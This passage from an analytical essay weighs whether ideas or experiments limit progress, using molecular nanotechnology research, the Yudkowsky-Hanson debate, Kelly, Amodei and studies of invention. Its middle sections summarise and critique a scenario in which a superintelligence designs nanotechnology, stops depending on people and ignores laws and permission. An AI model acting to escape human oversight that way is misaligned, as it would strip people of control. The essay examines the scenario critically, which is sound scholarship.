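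The predicted performance of the germanium tool had changed from mostly failing to working at room temperature, without any experiment on diamond. The later result is possible because the pull supplies energy, so the tool can finish in the less favourable state if the right bonds break first. But the outcome depends on how a simulation represents the pull, and only an experiment could show which paper was closer to the truth.

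The 2006 paper also gives the accuracy the tool needs. An isolated dimer can be up to 0.05 nm off target in the less forgiving direction, but the third dimer, which has to fit between two others, can be only 0.03 nm off. By the earlier formula for thermal motion, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre typically strays by 0.02 nm at room temperature, so it would exceed the 0.03 nm limit about one-seventh of the time. Reaching Merkle's target of one error in a billion would take a stiffness of roughly 170 newtons per metre. Cooling the arm to 80 kelvin nearly halves the thermal motion, and the team found that a crossbar on the handle halves it in the weakest direction. Still, the tool has to be much more accurate than the distance between neighbouring atoms alone would suggest.

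The fullest reply to Smalley's "short list" came in 2008 with *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*. After three years of calculation, Freitas and Merkle described nine tools and 65 reaction sequences for making diamond, carbon nanotubes and the tools themselves, and checked for plausible side reactions. If the calculations are right, the list is long enough to be useful, though its supporters accept that it is specialised. *Horizontal Ge-Substituted Polymantane-Based C2 Dimer Placement Tooltip Motifs for Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2006), on a related family of tools, states that no single tip can be expected to make every structure.

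Freitas's patent, *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, sets out a plan for making the first tool without already having one. Chemists would synthesise the tip molecules in bulk and attach them upside down to a surface. They would then grow diamond over the exposed backs for some hours, until each tip had a handle big enough for a machine to grip. One step, growing diamond on the attached molecules, had experimental support. A group led by Giraud had tethered similar cage molecules to silicon and grown diamond on them at 850 °C, and the number of crystals per square centimetre rose from under ten thousand to about a billion. But in another group's experiment, no diamond grew on cage molecules placed on molybdenum.

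### Experiments at Nottingham

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the Collaboration's only experimental team. He had argued against Drexler's ideas at length in a 2004 debate with a supporter. He also published technical objections to one of Freitas's two methods for making the tool. The Kurzweil Library's *How To Make a Nanodiamond* describes how Freitas worked through them with him in friendly correspondence. Moriarty remained sceptical of the larger vision but thought the reactions were worth testing. His experiments began in October 2008 with about $3 million over five years from a British government research council.

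He gave up on diamond after ten months because his team could not get a clear view of the surface. To place a dimer, an operator needs one image to find the site and another to check that the dimer has stayed there. An STM relies on an electric current, and pure diamond hardly conducts. An atomic force microscope, which senses the force between a probe and the surface, doesn't need a current, but only one group had ever imaged the atoms of the relevant diamond surface. Years of calculation had not exposed the problem because the position of every atom in a simulation is known from the start.

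The team switched to silicon, which is much easier to image. Atoms on the silicon surface they used form tilted pairs, with one atom higher than the other. The researchers could flip a chosen pair by pressing with the tip of an atomic force microscope, so that the lower atom became the higher one and the two atoms worked as a mechanical switch. This showed that force alone can rearrange bonds at a chosen place, but it didn't add or remove any atoms. Researchers eventually achieved controlled placement of carbon on silicon as well, in 2025 and 2026.

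The Nottingham team never got as far as testing the germanium tool, so its work provides little evidence about whether the tool would have worked. The work does show that the Collaboration had chosen its surface for the quality of the final product, not the ease of the first experiment. A conversation with a microscopist in 2001 might have moved the project to silicon several years earlier. That would have been a real gain from better thinking, but the laboratory work would still have been necessary.

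### Opinion in 2015

By 2015 the question of feasibility was open enough that Open Philanthropy, an organisation that advises on charitable grants, investigated nanotechnology as a possible source of global risk. Its staff interviewed five specialists, including Drexler, Moriarty and Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield. Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers, joined the interview with Drexler.

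Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing was feasible even in principle. The five generally thought some form of it plausible. Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials, and Jones doubted that machines made of soft biological molecules could lead to machines made of hard ones. None of them suggested that the letters between Drexler and Smalley had settled the matter. An earlier report by Britain's Royal Society had been dismissive, but its few pages on the subject relied on those letters, one other paper and the opinion of a Harvard chemist.

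The experts also disagreed about timing. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another supporter of the idea, thought an advanced version might be possible within ten years if there were substantial investment and agreement on a route. The other three expected it to take longer. Nobody made the investment, so the ten-year estimate was never properly tested. Open Philanthropy described its own work as shallow and did not try to judge the technical arguments, so its report is good evidence of how experts disagreed but does little to establish who was right.

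### Why progress stalled

The simplest explanation is a lack of money. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued its members' contributions of time and equipment at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, or $3.8 million in all. The US nanotechnology programme had more than $1.5 billion in the 2015 budget alone. Lack of money explains why only one laboratory tried to carry out the Collaboration's plan, but not why that laboratory dropped diamond with more than four years of its grant left. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. That sum could have paid for several teams to try different surfaces at once. If money was the limit, more thinking with the same equipment would have helped only by finding cheaper experiments or by persuading someone to fund the work.

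Drexler's supporters also blame a change in the meaning of the word "nanotechnology". Drexler had used it for machines that build with molecules. The official US definition, reproduced in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), also covers structures that have new properties because they are small, which includes much materials research. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians believed they were investing in Drexler's vision when the industry was offering stain-free trousers. On this account the obstacle was political, and cleverer designs or better microscopes would not have removed it.

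The change of meaning probably did cost the field money, but it can't be the full explanation. In his 2003 letters, Drexler counted current research on proteins, scanning probes and computational chemistry as progress towards his goal, but he saw no coordinated effort to combine it. He later told Open Philanthropy that disagreement about feasibility and about the best route was holding that effort back. Better arguments might in principle have produced agreement, but *Nanosystems* had been in print for 14 years when the National Research Council's committee examined the case for Drexler's goal, and the committee still asked for experiments.

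Poor design tools are the explanation that best supports the view that thinking was the limit. In his Open Philanthropy interview, Drexler said that soft nanotechnology, such as self-assembling protein machines, is difficult to design but fairly simple to make, while hard nanotechnology, such as machines made of diamond, is simple to design but nobody can make it yet. If he is right, better design tools could have sped up the soft route a great deal with the laboratories of the time, and the slow progress of protein design before machine learning fits that account. On the hard route, faster computers might have resolved the conflict between the simulations of 2004 and 2006, but they would not have enabled Moriarty to see his diamond.

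Jones thinks progress was slow mainly because the science is difficult, though he grants that ambitious and uncertain projects also have trouble getting funded. For diamond, this explanation has the best support because it alone matches what happened when a team tried. But the evidence is ten months of work by that one team, and another team might have found a way to image the surface. If Jones is right, r was low for the diamond route in those years. Better thinking could have helped most by leading researchers to start on silicon, and someone would still have had to build the tools, learn to use them and find out which of the 65 reaction sequences worked.

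## 2008 to 2025: the argument that a superintelligence could reason its way to nanotechnology

In 2008, the year Moriarty's team began its experiments, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a mind far better than ours would need very few experiments. His argument is the best-known version of the strong claim that thinking limits technology. It starts from the idea that people learn only a tiny part of what they could from their observations.

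### What a falling apple can show

Yudkowsky illustrated this in May 2008 with *That Alien Message*, a short story set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars start to brighten or dim, one star per second, and each change carries one bit of information. The stars stop after about seven weeks, and the 4,194,304 bits they have sent seem to form a picture. Another picture arrives ten years later, and then another. Physicists guess that the first picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space. The second rules out the main rival theory, and the third, which shows how the objects accelerate, forces a major correction. Later pictures hold few surprises.

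The senders live so slowly that half a billion years on Earth pass in three of their days. In that time, people work out the senders' physics, get onto their internet and use their laboratories to start building nanotechnology.

The people in the story represent an AI, and the slow aliens represent us. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein did not come close to using his observations efficiently. He adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely hypothesis.

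Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probability. That is a generous limit, since 30 bits could pick out one hypothesis from a billion equally likely ones. A stricter limit is that a bit tells an observer nothing about a quantity that has no correlation with it. This follows from Bayes's rule for how data change the odds between two theories, A and B:

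new odds = old odds × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

If both theories predict the same data, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however clever the observer is. Three frames of the falling apple from an ordinary webcam cover about 2 centimetres. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion, which over that distance is about a tenth of the width of an atom. A webcam can't detect this, so the three frames are no evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's. A very good mathematician might still think of general relativity while watching them, which is all that Yudkowsky claimed, but an engineer needs to know which hypothesis is true.

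Chemistry suits his argument better than gravity does. Physicists already know the laws that govern how atoms bond, so in principle a chemist could calculate the result of a reaction nobody has tried. The obstacle is doing the calculation accurately enough. Other facts a builder needs, such as what is contaminating a particular surface, don't follow from any law.

### The argument in four premises

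Yudkowsky (2006) applied this idea to nanotechnology in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Oxford University Press published in 2008. He used the same scenario in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, of which MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, hosts a later edition. In general terms the argument has four premises:

1. Existing observations contain far more information than people have drawn from them, so a superintelligence would need few new ones.
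2. It could work out by reasoning how proteins fold, and could therefore design proteins for particular jobs.
3. Proteins can build better molecular tools, and those tools can build better ones, until the result is molecular nanotechnology.
4. Only a few slow steps, near the beginning, have to go through human laboratories.

In the chapter, Yudkowsky guesses that the whole process might take about a week from when the AI can solve protein folding. He imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, so a week would give it more than 19,000 years of thinking. Each delivery would be a very long wait, so the AI would first try to get tools that respond quickly. Once it had them, it would no longer depend on people to carry out its experiments.

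The second premise has held up best. Yudkowsky says critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers, and that they have asked this less often since the AI system AlphaFold 2 appeared. His point is fair, although AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades.

For the first premise he cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. This shows that human knowledge is not an upper limit. But AlphaZero played millions of games in that time, and because the rules of Go are completely known, each game gave an exactly accurate result and cost almost nothing. Nobody has a simulator that good for a molecular factory. Yudkowsky makes a related point in the same essay, that a million failed attempts at nanotechnology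 would be too expensive, so an AI would have to apply abilities it had learned from cheaper problems.

The third premise is the route Drexler proposed in 1981, which still lacks the chemistry for getting from proteins to diamond-like machines. Yudkowsky relies on the detailed analysis of what nanotechnology could physically do. That analysis is mostly about finished machines, so it supports the claim that such machines are possible much better than the claim that they could be built by this route.

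The argument also requires all four premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%. Yudkowsky has warned against trusting stories with many details. He answers that his scenario is a lower bound, and that a smarter mind would find a better route than he can. This is a good reply if a step fails for a reason specific to that step, because another protein or reaction might take its place, but not if every route needs hundreds of rounds of trial and error.

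### Hanson's replies

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the growth of AI with Robin Hanson, the critic of design-ahead, in a series of blog posts, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They mainly argued about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world, and they discussed nanotechnology as a simpler case. Hanson had been sceptical of radical nanotechnology for years. His *Social Implications of Nanotech* (2003) lists five assumptions that separate it from ordinary nanotechnology, beginning with the ability to put atoms where we want them, and he thought the radical kind less likely.

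Hanson's main argument in the debate was that technologies depend on many suppliers and much accumulated know-how. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, and he understood remarkably early what those tools would look like. Yet the team never became radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much. He wrote that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

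He also pointed out that manufacturers often don't know how they achieve the quality they do. This is a serious problem for the first premise, because if the knowledge is in workers' habits and the quirks of particular machines, an AI could read everything ever published and still not find it. Hanson also said that Drexler's self-contained factories would have to handle their own quality control, waste and error recovery, which would take far more advanced AI than anyone had. This objection is weaker against Yudkowsky's scenario, which starts with such an AI.

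Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to discussing the chemistry in the comments under one of Hanson's posts. Hanson remarked that taking over the world might require more than a few mail-order proteins. Yudkowsky asked why, since ribosomes are already fairly general molecular factories and can reproduce. Hanson replied that he was only pointing out the extreme intelligence this assumed in a week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order proteins. Yudkowsky then turned to how much computing power a human-level mind needs, and they didn't return to the proteins. Yudkowsky was right that ribosomes prove molecular factories are possible. But a ribosome only joins amino acids into chains, and neither man named a reaction that would lead from those chains to a harder material.

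Yudkowsky also made a concession that bears on the fourth premise. He wrote that he could believe in a smooth, gradual development of nanotechnology, mainly because design and engineering would stay difficult even after people had solved manufacturing. When he read *Nanosystems*, he found Drexler's assumptions properly cautious except about debugging. Drexler assumed that a broken component fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer and still need an immense amount of work to make software run correctly.

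Yudkowsky was discussing nanotechnology built by people, and he would expect a superintelligence to debug far better. But existing data are especially unlikely to reveal hidden faults in a machine that nobody has built yet.

### "Thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly named this way of reasoning in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He quotes a version of the scenario in which an AI solves protein folding within hours and has its first nanodevice within days. He objects that people who reason this way confuse intelligence with work. He found the assumption stated openly in another essay, whose author thought even humans could probably overcome the remaining difficulties "given hundreds of years to think about it".

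Kelly argues that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading all the existing papers, because the necessary experiments haven't been done, and many of them take months or years. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run as fast as the computer allows, but researchers have to check it against real cells, which age at their normal rate. He grants that a superhuman AI would speed science up and ask questions no human would, but he denies that the discoveries would be instant.

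"Nothing new" goes too far. Physicists have obtained better measurements of the strong nuclear force by reanalysing data from JADE, a German collider experiment that stopped in 1986. Kelly's examples are also slow by nature, whereas a chemical bond forms in around a trillionth of a second and a bacterial ribosome adds more than ten amino acids a second. Molecular laboratories spend most of their time preparing samples, waiting for deliveries and getting instruments to work, and better organisation can shorten all of these. The argument about ageing cells therefore applies to nanotechnology only in that many of the necessary experiments haven't been done. Moriarty's team lost ten months because it could not see the surface, not because the chemistry was slow.

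### Six ways to avoid a slow experiment

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, replied to this kind of objection in 2025 on the website of their book, If Anyone Builds It. They accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but they list six ways to wait less: rereading old data, finding a faster test, running many rough tests in parallel, combining several questions in one test, building better instruments, and designing something that works whichever hypothesis is true.

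They mention AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation, as an example of rereading old data. This works because engineers know the mechanics and can measure the robot. When old data don't favour any answer over the others, Bayes's rule implies that someone has to make a new observation.

If there is a faster test that is just as reliable, switching to it has no downside. If the faster test is rougher, statisticians can calculate how many runs are needed to replace one run of the better test. Averaging n independent measurements divides the random error by √n, so a hundred runs of a test that is ten times noisier are as good as one run of the better test. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the runs share, such as the error from a faulty approximation used in every simulation.

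Thinking can reduce physical work by finding ways to combine tests. If exactly one of 1,000 samples is contaminated, an experimenter can find it with ten tests, all done at once, instead of up to 1,000. The experimenter gives each sample a different ten-digit binary number, then makes ten mixtures, one for each digit, containing a little of every sample with a 1 in that place. Writing 1 for each contaminated mixture and 0 for each clean one, in order, gives the number of the bad sample. This works only because the experimenter already knows that there is one bad sample and that the samples will not react with each other.

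Better instruments may matter most in the long run, since one good instrument speeds up every later experiment that uses it, but somebody has to build and test it first.

Designing for every hypothesis at once is practical when there are few of them. One open question with ten possible answers gives ten cases to cover, but five independent questions of that kind give 100,000. The truth also has to be among the guesses. Yudkowsky and Soares use the satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) as an example. NTS-2, a test satellite launched in 1977, had a clock with a relativity correction that operators could switch on, though Yudkowsky and Soares describe the GPS satellites as carrying two clocks, one corrected and one not. The operators left the correction off for about 20 days and found that the clock gained roughly 38 microseconds a day, within about 1% of Einstein's prediction. Then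 they switched it on. Preparing for both outcomes was practical because there was one question with two likely answers, and the engineers still did the experiment.

### The example of general relativity

Yudkowsky and Soares's main case study is general relativity. They write that eight years passed before the theory was tested on new data, from the solar eclipse of May 1919, and that the wait did not hold up real progress because the existing evidence was enough.

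The eight years fit a prediction Einstein made in 1911 from an unfinished theory, not the finished theory, which he completed in November 1915, three and a half years before the 1919 eclipse. In 1911 he calculated that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The finished theory gives roughly twice that, about 1.75. A German expedition went to Crimea to check the 1911 figure at the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians detained its leader. A good measurement that day would have contradicted Einstein's figure, so a new observation would have been useful in 1911.

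They are right about Mercury. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun creeps around slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds a century. Astronomers had known of the discrepancy since 1859. In general relativity the extra movement per orbit, in radians, is

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians, and 415 orbits a century make 43 arcseconds. The formula has no number that Einstein could have adjusted to fit. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso had made the same check on an earlier version of the theory and got only 18. So old data counted against a wrong theory and then supported the right one, without a new experiment. Those data were expensive, though, since they included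 a century and a half of timings of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun.

The rest of the evidence before 1919 was less clear. General relativity also predicts that sunlight should be slightly redder than light from the same atoms on Earth. In 1917 the astronomer Charles St. John looked for this effect at Mount Wilson in California and did not find it. Gas moving in the Sun's atmosphere hides it, and astronomers took decades to work this out. A careful thinker could reasonably have favoured Einstein in 1917, but would have had to explain away a failed test. The eclipse results also matched the theory less closely than Yudkowsky and Soares's word "precisely" suggests. The three telescopes gave about 2.0, 1.6 and 0.9 arcseconds, and the astronomers set the last result aside because heat had probably spoiled the telescope's focus.

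Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a more capable civilisation could have tested general relativity faster, by looking for the effects of black holes or by putting clocks on satellites. Those tests are quick only for people who already have the telescopes and rockets. Delays also matter more when building a machine than when testing a theory. No technology depended on general relativity in 1919, so waiting for a test did little harm, but an engineer whose molecular tool doesn't work can't move on to the next stage.

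### The Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares's other historical example, about clearing bottlenecks, is the Human Genome Project. Reading the full sequence of human DNA was planned to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. The project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and they add that most of the work came in the final two years, with improved methods and equipment.

The dates and costs are right for the version that the project declared complete in April 2003. The burst of work came somewhat earlier, since laboratories produced most of the draft sequence in little more than a year before June 2000. About 8% of the genome was still missing in 2003, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not handle. Researchers filled in nearly all of the missing part in 2022, using instruments that read much longer pieces of DNA.

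Thinking did save laboratory work in one respect. The public project first mapped large pieces of DNA and then sequenced them one by one. Its commercial rival, Celera, broke the whole genome into fragments, sequenced them in no particular order, and used computers to reassemble them. This replaced much of the mapping with calculation, although Celera also used the public project's data. The other large gain came from new automated sequencing machines, which engineers had to design, build and install.

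The example shows that capable people notice bottlenecks and work on them, but it is weak evidence that such people can remove them quickly. Finishing in 13 years instead of 15 is 1.15 times as fast, and the planners had counted on better technology from the start.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* takes a position between Yudkowsky's and Kelly's. Amodei assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. One of his tests for such an AI was whether it could prove unsolved theorems, which AI systems were doing regularly by 2026. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, uses the same definition.

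He names five things that would still limit it. The first is the speed of the outside world, since a clever observer doesn't make cells grow or hardware run any faster. Data may be missing, as in particle physics. Some systems are too complex to predict. People impose constraints through laws, habits and institutions. The fifth limit is the laws of physics.

Complexity is the least obvious of these. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten days, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Extra intelligence therefore improves the forecast little. But this matters more to someone predicting a natural system than to someone designing an artificial one. Drexler dealt with the folding problem by choosing stable, predictable proteins, and a machine designer can avoid chaotic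 parts in the same way.

Better thinking can also partly reduce the human constraints. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients.

For biology, he forecasts that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He thinks about one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half the progress in the field. Such discoveries often come from small projects that few people thought promising, which he takes as a sign that ingenuity matters more than money. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the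 same time. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from remembered successes, and scientists who make several discoveries may have benefited from better laboratories and colleagues as well as ingenuity.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a year, because experiments and hardware take time and researchers have to repeat them in sequence to learn "things that can't be deduced logically". If an animal experiment takes three months, researchers can run four in a row in a year and forty in a decade. They can't run the experiments in parallel if each depends on the result of the one before.

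### How many rounds

The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Amodei thinks that intelligence would increasingly find ways around the other limits, including by choosing better experiments. Yudkowsky wrote during his debate with Hanson that a well-designed mind "does not use zero data". Both treat AlphaFold as a sign of what is coming. They still disagree partly because they imagine different AIs. Amodei's obeys the law and waits for permission, while Yudkowsky's does neither. This difference matters a great deal for medicine, but much less for whether a molecular tool works.

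What divides them most is the fourth premise. Suppose a project needs N rounds of experiment, each of which must wait for the last, and a round takes a time τ. However fast the thinking, the project takes at least

T = N × τ

If each round takes a week, 5 rounds take about a month, 50 take a year, and 500 take nearly ten years. In Yudkowsky's scenario, N must be very small because the AI has already deduced almost everything it needs. Amodei expects many fields to have a minimum N that no amount of thinking can reduce. In the speed-up formula, cutting N from 500 to 5 would give an r of 100 for that part of the work.

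Neither has measured N for nanotechnology, and the history provides only weak evidence. DeGrado's small protein worked in the 1980s, but designers struggled with larger ones for decades. Two sets of simulations, in 2004 and 2006, gave conflicting results about whether the same diamond tool would work. This suggests that N was large for human designers with the tools of those years, but it doesn't show how far N would fall for a much better designer. One could test this by giving the same molecular design problem to designers of very different ability and counting the rounds each needs. Protein design comes close to that experiment, because the design software improved enormously within a few years while the laboratory methods changed much less.

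## What past inventions and research statistics show

Inventions from other fields allow a rougher test. If good ideas are scarce, some inventions should have appeared long after people had everything they needed to make them.

### Inventions that came late

A favourite example is the flying shuttle, which the English inventor John Kay patented in 1733. A shuttle carries the crosswise thread through the lengthwise threads on a loom, and weavers had always passed it from hand to hand. Kay added a wooden box on each side to catch the shuttle and a string that let the weaver jerk it across quickly. The economic historian Anton Howes, in *Is innovation in human nature?*, points out that this took only wood and string. It needed no new science, and wool had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages. Howes concludes that people often fail to innovate because it never occurs to them to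 try.

The economist John Kay, who shares the inventor's name, thinks the flying shuttle worked poorly until its users had made many small improvements. That would explain why the inventor earned so little from it, but not why nobody had tried it centuries earlier.

The history of the bicycle is better documented. Jason Crawford (2019) traces human-powered vehicles back to the early 1400s, when a Venetian engineer described a four-wheeled carriage driven by a loop of rope. For four centuries inventors designed carriages, which were probably too heavy to be practical. Then in 1817 Karl von Drais, a German baron, built a wooden machine with two wheels in line, which the rider pushed along with his feet at up to 12 miles an hour. Crawford doubts that bad roads or competition from horses explain the delay, since roads improved only after bicycles became common, and a bicycle was cheaper to buy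 and keep than a horse. IEEE Spectrum places more emphasis on roads, arguing that Drais's machine was too heavy and clumsy for the few hard surfaces of its day.

The bicycle's delay had two parts. Before 1817 nobody seems to have tried two wheels in line, which looks like a shortage of ideas. It then took 68 years to reach John Starley's chain-driven model of 1885, while builders added pedals, tried wire spokes and solid rubber tyres, and enlarged the front wheel until riders regularly fell over it. A better designer might have skipped the giant wheel, but would still have needed someone to make light, precise chains at a reasonable price.

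The idea for the wheeled suitcase was available long before there was much demand for it. Bernard Sadow, an American luggage executive, applied for his patent in 1970, about 5,000 years after the first wheels. Other people had put wheels on luggage decades earlier, with little success. Rail travellers could hire porters, and Sadow recalled that shops turned him down because men were expected to carry their bags. Demand grew with mass air travel, which took passengers across the long, smooth floors of airports.

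People tell these stories because they are surprising, so they don't show how common such delays are. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, used the AI model Claude to estimate how early each of a wide range of inventions could have appeared. Most came fairly soon after they became possible, according to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). The aeroplane needed an engine that was powerful for its weight, and such engines existed from about 1880. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, perhaps 15 years after the earliest feasible date. General anaesthesia, the stethoscope and reinforced concrete were among the few inventions that came very late.

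Even anaesthesia is a doubtful example of an invention delayed by the lack of an idea. The chemist Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that laughing gas might be useful in surgery, but surgeons took up anaesthesia only after a public demonstration with ether in 1846. For most of that time the idea was in print, but nobody had tested it properly on patients.

Potter's survey could overstate or understate how scarce ideas are. According to Crawford's blog, The Roots of Progress, anyone who says an invention could have come earlier has to check every part, material and manufacturing process, because a minor detail may have been the obstacle. A quick estimate can miss such details and make an invention look more overdue than it was. But the survey covers only inventions that somebody eventually made. It omits any device that has been possible since 1950 but that nobody has thought of yet, so it may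 understate the scarcity.

### Simultaneous discovery

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent in 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. They had searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901 (Kelly, *Convergence*, 2010). By 1961 another sociologist, Robert Merton, had collected about 260 cases. He argued that all discoveries are potentially multiple and that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception" (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014).

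A short gap between independent inventions suggests that the first inventor succeeded soon after the prerequisites existed, which supports the argument that prerequisites set the date. Suppose that once the prerequisites exist, independent inventors succeed at random, at an average rate of λ per year. The average wait for the first success is then 1/λ years, and so is the average gap between the first and the second. If rivals typically finish two years apart, having ten times as many inventors would bring the invention forward by an average of only 1.8 years.

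But historians can observe the gap between independent discoveries of the same thing only when it is short. Once a discovery is public, other people stop looking for it, so there is no record of who would have made it 20 years later. A fair estimate has to start from a full list of discoveries and count how many were made independently more than once.

Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* covers about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970. In 105 cases, more than one person had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one. In 72 cases, more than one had succeeded or come close. Potter had to judge which efforts were independent, but the share is high enough that multiple invention would still be common even if many of those judgments were wrong.

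For ordinary research the rate is much lower. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* cites a 1966 survey in which 1.2% of academics said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5%. A study of protein structures found 2.9%. If an abandoned idea has a 2 to 3% chance each year of being found by someone else, there is a better than even chance that nobody will have found it after 20 years. At 10% a year, which might be closer to the truth for an idea that everyone knows is important, that chance is 12%.

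Clancy concludes that science's main advances have plenty of backup discoverers but its details do not. The discoveries most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only later, because few people are looking for them. Some examples come from Cold War mathematics, where Americans were not held back by a lack of equipment. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

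Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiples on a larger scale by grouping 12,564 influential papers according to the older paper each had drawn citations away from. They found many papers that shared a predecessor and concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. However, two papers can draw citations away from the same predecessor without reporting the same discovery. Automated searches can also pick up findings that the same authors spread over several papers. This was true of 30 of the 80 papers checked for *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), while 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries.

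Even a perfect count of simultaneous discoveries wouldn't show what the prerequisites were, and some of those may have been ideas. Newton and Leibniz needed earlier mathematics to invent calculus, but no new apparatus. Ten times as many mathematicians in 1670 might have saved little time, but ten times as many from 1500 onwards could have sped up every earlier step too. The transistor, by contrast, also depended on better materials. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, but it almost certainly could not have worked with the materials of the time. Bell Labs built a working transistor in 1947, using much purer germanium. Simultaneous discovery is therefore good evidence that more people working on the last step would have saved little time, but it doesn't show how much time better thinking could have saved over the whole path.

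### New instruments

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Imagined Worlds* (1997) that new tools open new directions in science much more often than new concepts do. He counted about twenty scientific revolutions driven by tools and seven driven by concepts over five centuries. He drew on the historian Peter Galison, whose *Image and Logic* (1997) traces the history of particle physics through its detectors. Galison found that traditions of instrument-making often continued undisturbed while theories changed.

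Recent studies have replaced such lists with larger counts. *Discovery tools* covers all 533 discoveries that won Nobel prizes between 1901 and 2022 and classes 149 of them as methods or instruments. Ten of these, including the electron microscope and X-ray diffraction, each led to at least four later prizewinning discoveries. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) similarly traces the origins of more than 350 scientific fields.

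Instruments often prove useful in fields far from the ones they came from. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease* describes how Isidor Rabi's physics experiments led to nuclear magnetic resonance, now one of the main ways chemists determine a molecule's structure. Microwave technology gave chemists another way to do this, which led Harry Kroto to the fullerenes he discovered with Richard Smalley.

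A discovery can depend on a tool and still come long after it. *Predictable serendipity* (2026), a study of more than 750 major discoveries, finds that the supposedly lucky ones came shortly after a powerful new tool, and gives X-rays as an example. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them with a discharge tube in 1895. But physicists had been using suitable tubes since the 1870s without noticing the rays. In 1890 Arthur Goodspeed in Philadelphia accidentally made an X-ray picture and put it away without realising what it was.

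Tools also come from thinking. One of the ten in *Discovery tools* is Ronald Fisher's modern statistics, which is a set of ideas rather than apparatus. Another is PCR, a way of copying DNA that Kary Mullis devised in 1983. Biochemists had known of enzymes that copy DNA since the 1950s, and a 1971 paper had outlined the principle. *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, 2026) finds that the share of papers mainly contributing a method rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. The rise was steepest in the early 1990s, as cheap computers spread. The paper's definition of a method includes algorithms and software, so the increase could reflect more thinking about data as well as better apparatus.

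Not all discoveries need experiments. *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) finds that 23% of major discoveries since 1900 involved none. But only 6% involved neither experiments nor observation, so most of the 23% still depended on observation, often through a telescope.

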